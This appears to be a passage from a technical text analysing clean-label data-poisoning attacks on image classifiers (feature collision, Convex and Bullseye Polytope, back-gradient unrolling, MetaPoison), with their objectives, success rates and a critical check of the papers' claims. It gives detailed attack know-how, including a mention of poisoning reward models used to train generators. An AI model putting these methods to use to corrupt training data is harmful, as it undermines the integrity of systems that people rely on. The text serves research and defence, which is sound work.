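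### One poison on top of the target

Shafahi and colleagues call their version feature collision. Write $\phi(x)$ for the feature vector of an image $x$, $x^t$ for the target and $x^b$ for the base image. The poison is the image that minimises a sum of two distances:

$$x^p = \arg\min_x \; \|\phi(x) - \phi(x^t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - x^b\|^2$$

Minimizing the distance between feature vectors moves the poison towards the target, here the bird, in feature space. Minimizing the pixel distance keeps it looking like the base image, the dog, so that a person will still label it "dog". A larger value of the constant $\beta$ keeps the poison closer to the base image but makes its features match the target's less closely. Both distances can be small at once because some pixel changes that people can hardly see cause large changes in the extracted features. The influence attack exploits the same amplification.

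The search alternates between a gradient step on the pixels, which brings the feature vector closer to the target's, and a weighted average with the base image, which pulls the picture back towards the dog. The attacker needs only the feature extractor, not the victim's training set or loss. This is a realistic assumption when the victim downloads a well-known pretrained network.

A model trained without the poison would call it a bird, since its feature vector lies among those of birds. Once the poison is in the training set with the label "dog", training has to move the decision boundary until the poison is on the dog side. To see why the target comes along, take two classes and let the last layer compute the score $w \cdot \phi(x) + b$, with positive scores meaning "dog". The scores of poison and target can differ by at most

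$$|w\cdot\phi(x^p) - w\cdot\phi(x^t)| \le \|w\|\;\|\phi(x^p)-\phi(x^t)\|$$

An image's distance from the boundary is its score divided by $\|w\|$. So if the poison ends up in the dog region, further from the boundary than from the target, the target is in the dog region too. The target is not in the training set, so misclassifying it does not increase the training loss. Only the other bird photographs can keep the boundary from moving past the target, and only if their feature vectors are close enough to the target's.

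### The dog and fish experiment

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on the dog and fish task from the influence experiments, again with frozen features. In each of 1,099 trials, they chose a different test photograph as the target, added one poison to the training set and retrained the last layer. The attack succeeded every time. The poisoned model assigned the adversarial label a median probability of 99.6%, while accuracy on the test photographs fell by only 0.2% on average. The decision boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first epoch. A turn that large can leave accuracy almost unchanged if it is mostly in feature-space directions along which ordinary dogs and fish hardly vary.

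Shafahi and colleagues compared their attack's 100% success rate with that of the influence attack, which had succeeded on 57% of its targets with one altered photograph. The two figures come from different experiments, so the gap between them does not measure how much better feature collision is.

The two attacks had different limits on how they could change an image. The influence attack could make only changes that vanish when pixel values are rounded to whole numbers. The main collision experiment did not cap the change to any single pixel and limited changes only through the penalty $\beta$. In a supplement, Shafahi and colleagues repeated the experiment with each pixel's change capped at 2 on the scale from 0 to 255, and the attack again succeeded 100% of the time. This cap is looser than the influence attack's limit, because a change of 2 survives rounding, although they describe it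 as consistent with the earlier work.

The collision attack also added a photograph from the test set to the 1,800 training photographs, while the influence attack replaced one of the 1,800 with an altered version. The influence attack's results included only targets that the clean model had classified correctly. The collision attack's 1,099 targets included every test photograph, and a model with 99.5% accuracy misclassifies about five of those without any poison.

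The number of training photographs matters more for interpreting the 100% success rate. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit. Fitting each example exactly means solving one equation per example, and a system with fewer equations than unknowns normally has infinitely many solutions, as long as no photograph appears twice. The victim was therefore certain to fit the poison, however much its feature vector resembled that of a fish. Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% is not generally attainable and that they attained it because the layer had more weights than examples. The attack also succeeded on all 100 targets after they added 900 photographs of cats, but the third class raised the number of weights to 6,144.

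The influence attack also had 2,048 features and 1,800 photographs, so those numbers alone can't explain the gap between the two results. The victim models seem to have differed in how closely they fitted their data. Shafahi and colleagues report a training loss below $10^{-5}$, while the model in the influence experiment assigned a probability of only 77% to the label of one training photograph. Feature collision works best on a model that fits every example almost perfectly, because such a model has to fit the poison too.

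Frozen feature extractors remain common. Reward models score generated images to help train an image generator, and most of them rely on a frozen or partly frozen encoder such as CLIP. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) applies feature collision to reward models for this reason.

### The poison goes home when every layer trains

Shafahi and colleagues then let all the layers train. The victim network, a scaled-down version of the convolutional network AlexNet, started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-10 and trained for ten more epochs on the same data with a poison image added. The target was an image of an aeroplane, and the poison was an image of a frog.

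The search had succeeded in making the poison and target overlap in feature space before this extra training. Afterwards, the poison was back among the frogs, while the target was still among the aeroplanes and the boundary between the classes had not moved.

The poison collides with the target in feature space because its perturbation exploits defects in the early layers, whose filters respond to pixel patterns that mean nothing to a person. When the features are frozen, those filters can't change, so training has to move the decision boundary to fit the poison. When all layers train, gradient descent can reduce the loss on the poison by correcting the filters so that they no longer respond to the pattern, and the poison's feature vector is then that of a frog again. Training on perturbed images with correct labels is known as adversarial training, a standard defence against evasion attacks,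 and a single poison of this kind has a small amount of the same effect.

To prevent the correction, Shafahi and colleagues gave the network something it could not unlearn so cheaply. Before the search, they blended a faint copy of the target into each base image:

$$x^b \leftarrow \gamma\,x^t + (1-\gamma)\,x^b$$

With $\gamma = 0.3$, the target aeroplane is blended into the poison at 30% opacity, and filters that did not respond to it would also miss features the network uses to recognise aeroplanes. The attack also used about 50 poisons, each made from a different base image. To keep the target in its own class, the network would need features that separate it from all the poisons at once, which a network of moderate size did not learn in the time available.

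With 50 poisons, the attack succeeded in about 60% of trials that aimed to have a bird classified as a dog. When the aim was to have aeroplanes classified as frogs, the rate was 53% for random targets and 70% for the 50 aeroplanes that the clean network classified least confidently. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that such outliers are easier to attack, which is plausible because few other images of their class lie near them in feature space. The evidence is weak, however, because the 17-point gap is only about one and a half standard errors if they tested 30 random aeroplanes, as in their other settings. A fainter overlay of 20% did worse, and success rose with the number of poisons.

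Even when the attack worked, the boundary of the last layer again turned by no more than fractions of a degree. With trainable features, the training that drew the poisons back towards the frogs also moved the target's feature vector across the boundary. When the features are frozen, the attack instead works by moving the boundary past the target.

Shafahi and colleagues also found that the attack failed when they left out any one of three ingredients: the overlay, the variety of base images, or the search for a feature collision. They show this for only one aeroplane, so the result illustrates their explanation more than it tests it.

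### Are the overlaid images still clean-label?

The poisons are not clean by the usual pixel bound, since a 30% overlay can exceed it several times over. Whether they pass the stricter-sounding test of an expert observer depends on people's judgement, and nobody collected any labels. Shafahi and colleagues expected them to pass, but admit that the poisoned frogs "do not always look clean" and find the dogs more convincing. Their argument that the poisons would escape notice also assumes that the labeller doesn't know the target and doesn't see all the poisons side by side, where fifty dogs with the same faint bird in the same place would be much more suspicious than one.

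Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues repeated the experiment under conditions close to the original in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), which includes an example of a cat altered beyond recognition. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of their 100 trials, and the success rate fell to 7% when they limited the change to 8 per pixel. Because the limit rules out every large change, including the overlay, the test can't show which of them the attack needed. It does show that feature collision's success against a network with trainable layers depended on changes well beyond what most researchers now accept as clean. The rate of about 60% is better read as the result of an attack between clean-label poisoning and label flipping, because each poison visibly contains part of the target under the wrong label.

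### Surrounding the target

In all of these experiments, the attacker has the victim's feature extractor. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, considered an attacker who doesn't. This attacker can train surrogate models, networks that stand in for the victim's, and look for poisons that work on all of them, hoping the poisons will also work on the victim's network.

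The obvious extension of feature collision asks each of $k$ poisons to collide with the target in each of $m$ surrogates:

$$L_{\text{FC}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{\|\phi^{(i)}(x^p_j) - \phi^{(i)}(x^t)\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(x^t)\|^2}$$

The division keeps a surrogate with long feature vectors from dominating the sum. Zhu and colleagues found two faults with this objective. First, every poison has to match hundreds or thousands of feature entries in every surrogate, and often the easiest way to do that is to make the target visible in the poison image. When they altered photographs of hooks to match a fish in feature space, a fish's tail appeared in one picture and almost a whole fish in another. Second, a close match in the surrogates need not be a close match in the victim, whose features the attacker has never seen.

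They looked for the weakest condition on the poisons that would still force the target's label to change. Write $p_1,\dots,p_k$ for the feature vectors of the poisons and $t$ for that of the target. Zhu and colleagues proved that every linear classifier which gives all the poisons the label $\ell$ also gives $t$ the label $\ell$ exactly when $t$ is a weighted average of the poisons:

$$t = \sum_{j=1}^k c_j\,p_j, \qquad c_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^k c_j = 1$$

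The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the poisons. It is a line segment for two poisons, a triangle for three, and in general a convex polytope, which gives the attack its name.

One half of the proof takes a few lines. A linear classifier gives each class a score of the form $w\cdot z + b$ and chooses the class with the highest score. For any other class $i$, let $d_i(z)$ be the score of $\ell$ minus the score of $i$, which again has the form $w\cdot z + b$. If the classifier labels every poison $\ell$, then $d_i(p_j) > 0$ for every $j$. Because the weights $c_j$ add up to 1, the constant $b$ passes through the average unchanged, and

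$$d_i(t) = d_i\Big(\sum_j c_j\,p_j\Big) = \sum_j c_j\,d_i(p_j) > 0$$

The sum is positive because no weight is negative and at least one is positive. This holds for every other class, so $\ell$ has the highest score at $t$ as well. For the converse, suppose $t$ lies outside the convex hull, and let $u$ be the point of the hull nearest to it. The hyperplane that bisects the segment from $u$ to $t$ at right angles has all the poisons on one side and the target on the other, so some linear classifier separates them.

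A two-dimensional example shows the effect of this condition. Two poisons lie at $(0,2)$ and $(2,0)$, and the target lies halfway between them at $(1,1)$. A linear classifier with two classes scores a point $(x,y)$ as $ax + by + c$ and assigns the adversarial label when the score is positive. If it gives both poisons that label, then $2b + c > 0$ and $2a + c > 0$. The target's score, $a + b + c$, is the average of those two numbers, so it is also positive and the target gets the adversarial label too.

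Each of those poisons is 1.41 away from the target. A single poison at $(1.2, 1.2)$ in their place would be only 0.28 away, but the line $x + y = 2.2$ would still separate it from the target, since the poison's coordinates add up to 2.4 and the target's to 2. Whether the victim's classifier learns that line depends on its other training images, but the line is a natural choice if the target's own class clusters around $(0.8, 0.8)$. Adding a poison at $(1.3, 1.1)$ would not help the attacker, because it lies on the same side of the line as the first. Zhu and colleagues show a similar picture, in which a linear classifier gets the target right even though two poisons are the nearest training points to it.

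The guarantee holds only if, in the victim's own feature space, the classifier gives all the poisons their label and the target lies in their convex hull. Zhu and colleagues used five poisons, which span at most four dimensions of a space that has hundreds, so the target can be close to the hull but almost never lies exactly in it. They therefore suppose that the attack still works if the target is within some small distance $\rho$ of a suitable point. With feature collision, the target has to be within $\rho$ of one of the poisons. With the polytope, it can be within $\rho$ of any point of the convex hull. This allows a larger region and leaves more room for differences between the surrogates and the victim.

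The attack looks for poisons whose convex hull passes as close to the target as possible:

$$\min_{\{x^p_j\},\,\{c^{(i)}_j\}} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^m \frac{\big\|\phi^{(i)}(x^t) - \sum_{j} c^{(i)}_j\,\phi^{(i)}(x^p_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(x^t)\|^2}$$

The weights in each surrogate must be non-negative and add up to 1. They can differ between surrogates, so the target may lie in a different part of each polytope. No pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The search alternates between finding the best weights for the current poisons and taking one gradient step on the pixels, after which it cuts back any change that exceeds $\varepsilon$.

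### Poisons for extractors the attacker has not seen

Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 by trying to make victim models classify a particular frog image as a ship. They repeated the test with 50 different frog images as targets. The surrogate and victim models were pretrained on the same 48,000 images. Each victim's last layer was then trained on 500 other images, five of which (1%) were poisoned ship images. The perturbation bound was 25.5 on the scale from 0 to 255.

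The attacker had 18 surrogates, three from each of six architectures. During the search, Zhu and colleagues kept on dropout, which disables a random part of the network at each step, so that each surrogate behaved like many slightly different ones. Six of the eight victims shared an architecture with some of the surrogates but had different weights, and the other two had architectures that the attacker had not used. Feature collision with the same surrogates did not succeed more than 50% of the time on any victim. The polytope attack's success rate was near or above 50% on most of them, and its poisons showed fewer traces of the frog.

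When the victim trained all its layers, the polytope attack on the last layer's features almost never worked. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the whole network generalises well enough to tell poisoned ships from a frog, even though its last layer alone can't. They then imposed the polytope condition on the features at several depths at once, without any overlay. The success rate rose above 60% on every victim that shared an architecture with a surrogate, but stayed low on GoogLeNet, whose design has little in common with the surrogates' designs.

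Schwarzschild and colleagues object that the comparison with feature collision was uneven, because one attack worked under a pixel bound and the other under a penalty. They ran both attacks with several surrogates and a bound of 8, against victims with frozen features and 2,500 training images. Against architectures that the attacker had not seen, the success rates depended on the number of poisons:

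| Poisons | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.5% | 22% |
| 100 | 33% | 28% |
| 250 | 69% | 37% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. In the last row, feature collision does clearly better, although it uses 250 poisons, as many images as the victim has for a whole class. This is probably because a few poisons surrounding the target are enough to satisfy the polytope condition. The rest may then contribute little, whereas feature collision places every poison next to the target. The advantage that Zhu and colleagues found may therefore be limited to attacks with very few poisons.

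The same study found that shrinking the bound from 25.5 to 8 lowered the polytope attack's success rate only from 88% to 80%, while feature collision's fell to 7%. This difference may come from the victim networks rather than from the polytope attack needing smaller changes, because the polytope attack was tested on a victim with frozen features and feature collision on one that trained every layer.

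### The target in the middle

The polytope condition is also satisfied when the target is barely inside the convex hull. In the two-dimensional example, a target at $(0.2, 1.8)$ lies on the segment between the poisons, with weights 0.9 and 0.1, so the polytope objective is zero. If the victim's features differ slightly from the surrogate's and the target moves to $(-0.1, 2.1)$, it is past the end of the segment and a line can separate it from both poisons. A target at $(1,1)$ would have to move much further to pass the end.

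Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, observed that the earlier attack stops improving once the target has crossed the edge of the polytope, and that it tends to leave the target close to the edge. Their remedy is to fix all the weights at $1/k$, which asks the mean of the poisons' feature vectors to coincide with the target:

$$\min_{\{x^p_j\}} \; \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^m \frac{\big\|\phi^{(i)}(x^t) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j}\phi^{(i)}(x^p_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(x^t)\|^2}$$

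Zhu and colleagues had already considered equal weights, but they wrote that fixing them turns the polytope objective into feature collision. This is a mistake, as Aghakhani and colleagues point out in an appendix. A standard identity shows the difference. For one surrogate, with $\bar p$ for the mean of the poisons' feature vectors and leaving out the common scaling,

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^k \|p_j - t\|^2 = \|\bar p - t\|^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^k \|p_j - \bar p\|^2$$

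Feature collision minimises the left side. With equal weights, the polytope objective becomes the Bullseye objective, which contains only the term $\|\bar p - t\|^2$. The remaining term measures how far the poisons are spread around their own mean, which feature collision penalises and Bullseye Polytope ignores. With poisons at $(0,2)$ and $(2,0)$ and the target at $(1,1)$, the Bullseye objective is zero, while the average squared distance minimised by feature collision is 2, all of which comes from the spread term. The two objectives agree only when there is a single poison.

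Zhu and colleagues relied on this mistake to argue that the polytope is a looser requirement than feature collision, but their conclusion still holds. The polytope objective uses the best possible weights, so it is never larger than the Bullseye objective, which by the identity is never larger than the feature collision objective. Bullseye Polytope is therefore stricter than the polytope attack and looser than feature collision.

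Fixing the weights also saves most of the computing time. Zhu and colleagues had expected the search for weights to take much less computation than the gradient step through the networks. But when Aghakhani and colleagues timed Convex Polytope with frozen features, making five poisons took 1,002 minutes (about 17 hours) on a graphics processor, and about 15 of those hours went into the search for weights. Bullseye Polytope took 47 minutes in the same setting.

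Its success rate was also higher. One version of the attack averages each poison's features over three random dropout draws. Against victims with frozen features, this version took 88 minutes and beat the polytope attack by 7.44 percentage points on average over the course of the search. When all layers were trained and both attacks matched features at several depths, the plain version beat the polytope attack by 18.25 points and took 15 minutes, while the version with averaging beat it by 26.75 points and took 98 minutes. The polytope attack took 1,180 minutes. Neither attack worked on GoogLeNet.

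Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether the gain came from centring the target or merely from fixing the weights instead of searching for them. They ran the attack with nine other sets of fixed weights, and it generally did better when the weights were more even, especially on architectures that the attacker had not seen. The weights that the original attack finds have an entropy of about 1.70 bits, roughly the same as equal weights on three of the five poisons. This experiment is the best evidence for the central idea. Aghakhani and colleagues also argue, from a theorem about functions that don't depend on the order of their inputs, that only a mean of the poisons should matter. However, the theorem concerns the mean under some suitable feature map, which need not be the victim's extractor, and they acknowledge that they have no formal proof.

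When the attack fails, it is often because the victim's own training images include some from the target's class that lie very close to the target and keep it in that class. Victims also place some poisons in the target's class. With five poisons, the victims gave the poisons their own label only 84% of the time, so the first condition of the guarantee often fails as well. The success rate rose from 28% with three poisons to 57.75% with ten. Loosening the pixel bound raised the rate from 4.5% at a bound of about 2.5 to 33% at about 8 and 42.5% at 25.5, but the rate stayed near 40% at larger bounds. The attack can thus work, at a lower rate, with changes as small as most researchers require. The choice of classes mattered somewhat, with an average success rate of 40.83% over all 90 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, compared with 47.25% for frogs and ships.

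The gain depends on what the attacker knows about the victim. All the rates so far assume surrogates trained on the same images as the victim's extractor. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained surrogates and victims on separate halves of the data, the success rates of both polytope attacks fell to between 20% and 25%, and centring the target brought almost no improvement. Schwarzschild and colleagues gave the attacker a single network and found a sharper contrast. If the victim used that network with frozen features, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of trials on CIFAR-10 and in all of them on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, at a bound of 8. On other architectures it succeeded in about 10%. Researchers still treat these methods as the standard attacks of their kind. For example, *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training data, tests its defence on feature collision,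 Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching.

Matching a mean also helps answer the objection that such attacks work on only one image file. Schwarzschild and colleagues confirmed this weakness in the earlier methods. Mirroring the target picture cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 7% and that of the polytope attack from 88% to 40%. Aghakhani and colleagues replaced the target's feature vector with the average over several pictures of the same object. They used photographs of 14 cars, each taken from many angles, and tried to have them classified as frogs. Using five pictures of a car instead of one, while keeping the number of poisons at five, raised success on angles the attacker had not used by more than 16 points, to 49.56%, against victims with frozen features.

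## Attacks that look ahead through training

A victim who trains from scratch has no finished feature extractor, so the attacker has no fixed features to match, and influence estimates are nearly useless. The attacker can still imitate the victim's training. In unrolled training, the attacker trains a surrogate model for a few steps on data that include the poisons, then measures the adversarial loss. Every training step is differentiable, so the attacker can trace the loss back through the steps to the poisons' pixels and change them to lower the loss.

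Write $R(\theta,\Delta)$ for the training loss on the poisoned data and $A(\theta)$ for the adversarial loss. With two steps, the attacker computes

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta R(\theta_0,\Delta), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta R(\theta_1,\Delta)$$

and then updates the poisons with a step size $\eta$:

$$\Delta \leftarrow \Delta - \eta\,\nabla_\Delta A(\theta_2)$$

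The gradient in the update follows from the rule for the full chain of training steps, $J_{k+1} = (I-\alpha H_k)J_k - \alpha M_k$, where $J_k$ is the derivative of the parameters after $k$ steps with respect to the perturbations. The starting weights do not depend on the poisons, so $J_0 = 0$ and $J_1 = -\alpha M_0$. One more application of the rule gives $J_2$, and multiplying by the gradient of the adversarial loss gives

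$$\nabla_\Delta A(\theta_2)^\top = -\alpha\,\nabla A(\theta_2)^\top (M_0 + M_1) + \alpha^2\,\nabla A(\theta_2)^\top H_1 M_0$$

The part with $M_0 + M_1$ sums the poisons' direct effects at each step. The part with $H_1$ corrects for the poisons having already moved the network before the second step. Because $H_1$ includes the curvature of the loss on the clean images, this correction begins to capture how training on those images counteracts the poisons. An attacker who looks only one step ahead gets no information about that counteracting effect.

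### Running training in reverse

Early poisoning attacks relied on conditions that hold at an exact minimum of the training loss, which a deep network rarely reaches. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, replaced the minimum with the weights after a fixed number of gradient-descent steps, between 60 and 200 in their experiments, and differentiated through all those steps.

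The backward pass needs the weights at every step. To avoid storing them all, back-gradient optimisation reconstructs them by running gradient descent in reverse:

$$\theta_{k-1} \approx \theta_k + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta R(\theta_k)$$

This formula is only approximate, although Muñoz-González and colleagues count gradient descent with a fixed step size among the procedures that can be traced back exactly. The forward step used the gradient at $\theta_{k-1}$, which is unknown on the way back, so the reversed step uses the gradient at $\theta_k$ instead. Errors also grow where training pulls nearby weights together, because running it backwards pushes them apart.

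The method worked on simple models. When poisons made up 15% of the training data, error rose to as much as 30% for two linear spam filters and to 25% for a network with ten hidden neurons. In a test on handwritten digits, the attacker wanted a linear classifier to read 8s as 3s. The error rate on 8s rose from about 20% to 50% when poisons made up less than 4% of the training data.

The attack then failed on a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters. When Muñoz-González and colleagues added ten poisons to 1,000 training digits from three classes, the network's error rose only slightly. Under the same conditions, a linear classifier's error rose from 2% to 4.3%. They wrote that deep networks "seem to be more resilient", at least in this simple case and against so few poisons, and said the main limitation of their work was that they had not tested deep networks thoroughly. Later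 papers often repeat the conclusion without these reservations.

The failure is weak evidence about clean-label targeted attacks, because the poisons carried false labels and were meant to raise the error on all test digits. Ten poisoned images in a thousand are much more likely to change one prediction than to change hundreds.

### Two steps and 24 surrogates

In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) made unrolling work on deep networks by looking ahead only two training steps and computing this look-ahead on many surrogate models at once.

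An attacker who unrolls the training of one surrogate gets a gradient that is correct only for that surrogate at that point in training. Huang and colleagues found that poisons fitted to a single network overfit to its weights at that epoch and failed to steer newly initialised networks. Such overfitting is easy because 500 small CIFAR-10 images give the attacker about 1.5 million pixel values to adjust in order to lower a single loss value. The search can therefore exploit quirks of that network's filters that another network will not share.

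MetaPoison uses 24 surrogates, one trained for a single epoch, another for two, and so on. To update the poisons, the attacker copies each surrogate, trains the copy for two steps on data that include the poisons, and measures the adversarial loss. The attacker averages the 24 losses, differentiates the average with respect to the poisons' pixels, changes the poisons, and cuts back any change that exceeds the bounds. Then the attacker discards the copies and trains each surrogate for one more epoch on clean data. A surrogate that has completed its last epoch starts again from new random weights. The attacker updates the poisons 60 times, so most surrogates restart two or three times.

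The average favors only pixel changes that work on many networks and at many stages of training. However, the surrogates train on clean data, so every look-ahead starts from a network that has never trained on poisons, whereas the victim's network trains on them in every epoch.

MetaPoison lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. It also lets the attacker shift the colours of the whole image slightly, under a separate bound, so the total change to a pixel can exceed 8.

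### Why a short look-ahead can be enough

Huang and colleagues give several reasons for stopping after two steps. One is a theorem by Shaban and colleagues that the error from truncating the look-ahead shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. This is weaker support than it sounds. Suppose that a poison pushes one parameter with constant force and the training loss has constant curvature $h$ in that direction. After $K$ steps, the parameter has moved by the fraction

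$$1 - (1-\alpha h)^K$$

of its eventual shift. If $\alpha h = 0.5$, two steps cover 75% of the shift. If $\alpha h = 0.01$, they cover 2%, and even 200 steps cover only 87%. The missing part shrinks exponentially in both cases, but in the flat direction two steps capture almost nothing of the eventual shift.

Another reason is numerical error. The backward pass multiplies by a factor $(I - \alpha H_k)$ for every step. In a direction where the loss curves downwards, that factor is greater than 1. A factor of 1.1 magnifies a rounding error almost 200 million times over 200 steps, but only 1.21 times over two.

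They also argue that a long look-ahead fits the poisons to one training run. The exact gradient for a particular starting point and batch order contains a lot of detail about that run that doesn't help against a victim whose run is different. A short look-ahead leaves out most of this detail.

Their own experiments support the more modest claim that looking two steps ahead gives most of the benefit with less computation than looking further. Poisons computed with a single step were clearly worse, two to nine steps gave about the same success rate, and twelve did slightly better, so a long look-ahead did no harm within this range.

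The number of surrogates mattered much more. Poisons computed on one surrogate were ineffective, and the success rate rose as surrogates were added, levelling off at around 24. The evidence that reinitialisation helps is weaker. The success rate was 60% with it and 51% without it. If each figure comes from 100 victims, the difference has a standard error of about seven points and could be due to chance.

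The poisons also do not have to succeed within two steps. Huang and colleagues measured an adversarial loss that falls below zero when the network gives the target the adversarial label. In one attack, the average loss after the look-ahead fell from about 9 to 4 as they improved the poisons, then stayed there, so two steps of training on the poisons were never enough, on average, to change a surrogate's prediction. However, a victim trains on the poisons for many epochs, and the small effects add up. In another experiment, they trained 72 victims at each of three poison budgets and tracked the loss for one target bird. The loss rose to about 12 without poisons, stayed around zero with a 0.5% budget and fell to about −6 with a 5% budget. Training and validation accuracy curves were indistinguishable across the three groups.

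### Success in fine-tuning and from scratch

Huang and colleagues first repeated the CIFAR-10 fine-tuning experiment in which feature collision had reached a success rate of about 60% with 50 poisons and a faint overlay of the target. MetaPoison reached 100% with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images and no overlay. For this comparison, Huang and colleagues switched off the colour shift, so the poisons stayed within the usual pixel bound of 8. However, the attacker had a large advantage because the look-ahead started from the same pretrained weights as the victim.

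Huang and colleagues drew their smaller sets of poisons, including the set of 25, from 5,000 that they had computed together. In a separate test, 500 poisons drawn from such a set worked better than 500 computed as a set of their own. They attribute this to the larger number of adjustable pixels, which makes good solutions easier to find. The result also indicates that the poisons work largely independently of one another, unlike the corners of a polytope, which surround the target only as a group.

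When victims trained from scratch, MetaPoison succeeded in 40% to 90% of trials at a 1% budget, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. It made ResNet20, a 20-layer network, classify the target bird as a dog in 72% of trials. Success fell most steeply between budgets of 1% and 0.1%, but some attacks still worked with five poisons, and occasionally one poisoned dog image was enough. Feature collision never succeeded at any budget. Accuracy on other images hardly changed unless the attacker poisoned 10% of the training set.

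Each of these rates comes from 60 victims, six for each of only ten targets. Huang and colleagues found that success varied widely between targets of the same class. In the worst case, where the attack has the same result on all six victims of a target, a rate of 72% has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

The victim networks were also easier to attack than well-trained ones. They were trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly shifting and mirroring the training images, and the ResNet20 models reached only about 80% accuracy. Augmentation lowered the success rate somewhat in Huang and colleagues' tests, and Geiping and colleagues later measured a 42.5% success rate for MetaPoison on an 18-layer network trained with it. The poisons also worked, at varying rates, on architectures the attacker had not used and on a commercial cloud service.

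### Where the poisons lie in feature space

MetaPoison's objective does not require the poisons to resemble the target, so Huang and colleagues checked whether they did. They took a successful fine-tuning attack with five poisons and plotted the feature vectors from the second-to-last layer in two dimensions. One axis ran between the centres of the two classes, and the other followed the weights of the last layer. Before fine-tuning, the poisons lay apart from the target and outside its class. After fine-tuning, the target had crossed the boundary into the poisons' class.

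This is good evidence against a collision in that layer. Projecting points onto two perpendicular axes never increases the distance between them, so points far apart in the plot are at least as far apart in the full feature space.

In plots of a network trained from scratch with 50 poisons, the target drifted from the birds towards the dogs during training, and the poisoned dogs lay on the side of their class that faced the birds. In the earlier layers of the trained network, the poisons lay among the birds, and they joined the dogs only in the last layer plotted. Huang and colleagues infer that the poisons take on features of the target at every level, from edges and patches of colour upwards. Overlap in a projection is weaker evidence than separation, since distant points can land in the same place. But the plots suggest that MetaPoison uses similarity to the target without forcing the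 feature vectors to coincide.

### Aims that feature matching cannot serve

Feature matching can only make the network give the target the label of the base images. An attacker who unrolls training can instead choose any adversarial loss and any base images, and Huang and colleagues tried two such variations.

In an attack called self-concealment, the poisons come from the target's own class and push the target out of it. For example, a person could submit altered photographs of themselves so that a face-recognition system later fails to identify them. The attack succeeded on 100% of victims when the target was a bird and on 95% when it was an aeroplane. Any wrong label counted as a success, which is easier to achieve than one particular wrong label. The poison budget was also large, at 5,000 images, which is 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set and every training image of the class.

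They also spread the poisons over all ten classes, with 1% of the training set from each. This is useful for datasets with many classes, because a single class out of 1,000 holds only about 0.1% of the images and may not provide enough poisons. On average, 40% to 50% of victim models misclassified the target bird as whichever class the attacker had chosen.

When Huang and colleagues changed the attack's goal to raising the error on all images, the error rose by only a few percentage points.

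### Two counts of the same cost

Huang and colleagues say MetaPoison needs 5,760 passes per poison, each consisting of one forward and one backward computation through a network. They report that making 500 poisons takes about six hours on one graphics processor. Geiping and colleagues, a group that includes Huang and all four of Huang's *MetaPoison* coauthors, put the computation at 8,893 epochs. An epoch runs 50,000 images through the network, so the second figure looks much larger.

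The two units are closer than they appear. A look-ahead step needs clean images as well as poisons, and in practice the attacker works through the whole training set for each one. So whenever one poison passes through a network, the other 50,000 images do too, and 5,760 passes per poison amount to 5,760 epochs of computation. The rest of the difference comes from what each count includes:

| Part of the work | Huang and colleagues | Geiping and colleagues |
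|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead: 2 steps × 2 for differentiating back × 60 updates × 24 surrogates | 5,760 | 5,760 |
| Training the surrogates further between updates | not counted | 2,880 |
| Bringing the surrogates to their staggered starting points | not counted | 253 |
| Total | 5,760 | 8,893 |

The last component should be 276 epochs, not 253, because the surrogates start with 0 to 23 epochs of training and those numbers add up to 276. This makes the total 8,916. The row above has a larger error, an overcount. Geiping and colleagues double the epochs counted for training the surrogates further, as they do for the look-ahead, but the attacker never differentiates back through that training. Without the doubling, it takes 1,440 epochs, and the total is about 7,500.

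Six hours for 7,500 epochs is about three seconds per epoch, which is plausible for the small six-layer network that Huang and colleagues used by default. Their per-poison count understates how much computation MetaPoison needs relative to feature collision. They compare 5,760 passes for MetaPoison with 12,000 for feature collision and conclude that the two need similar computation, apart from pretraining. But feature collision passes only the poisons through the network, so 500 poisons require 6 million image passes, compared with 288 million for MetaPoison. On ImageNet, with more than a million training images and larger networks, Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would take over 500 days on one processor.

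### Exact gradients through a whole training run

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) computed exact gradients through entire training runs, for models with up to two billion parameters. Such a gradient, which they call a metagradient, gives the rate at which some property of the trained model changes with any continuous feature of the training setup, such as the pixels of the training images. Because of this result, part of an earlier claim by both Huang and colleagues and Geiping and colleagues, that the full bilevel problem is intractable for deep networks, no longer holds.

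The REPLAY algorithm recovers the weights from each training step in reverse order, without storing them all or running training backwards. It fixes all the randomness in training, so a run restarted from a saved point repeats exactly. It divides the run into $k$ segments and saves the weights at the start of each. Beginning with the last segment, it repeats the training there, saves the weights at $k$ points within it, and continues in this way until it reaches single steps. It then deletes those weights and moves to the previous segment. For a run of $T$ steps, this requires storing about $k\log_k T$ sets of weights and running training $1+\log_k T$ times.

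In the earlier example of 39,000 training steps on a network of ten million parameters, storing every step took 1.6 terabytes. With $k = 34$, REPLAY would store about 100 sets of weights, or 4 gigabytes, and train four times instead of once. Differentiating back through each step adds two to three times the work of an ordinary backward pass. This is a lot of computation for one update of the poisons, but it is quite feasible.

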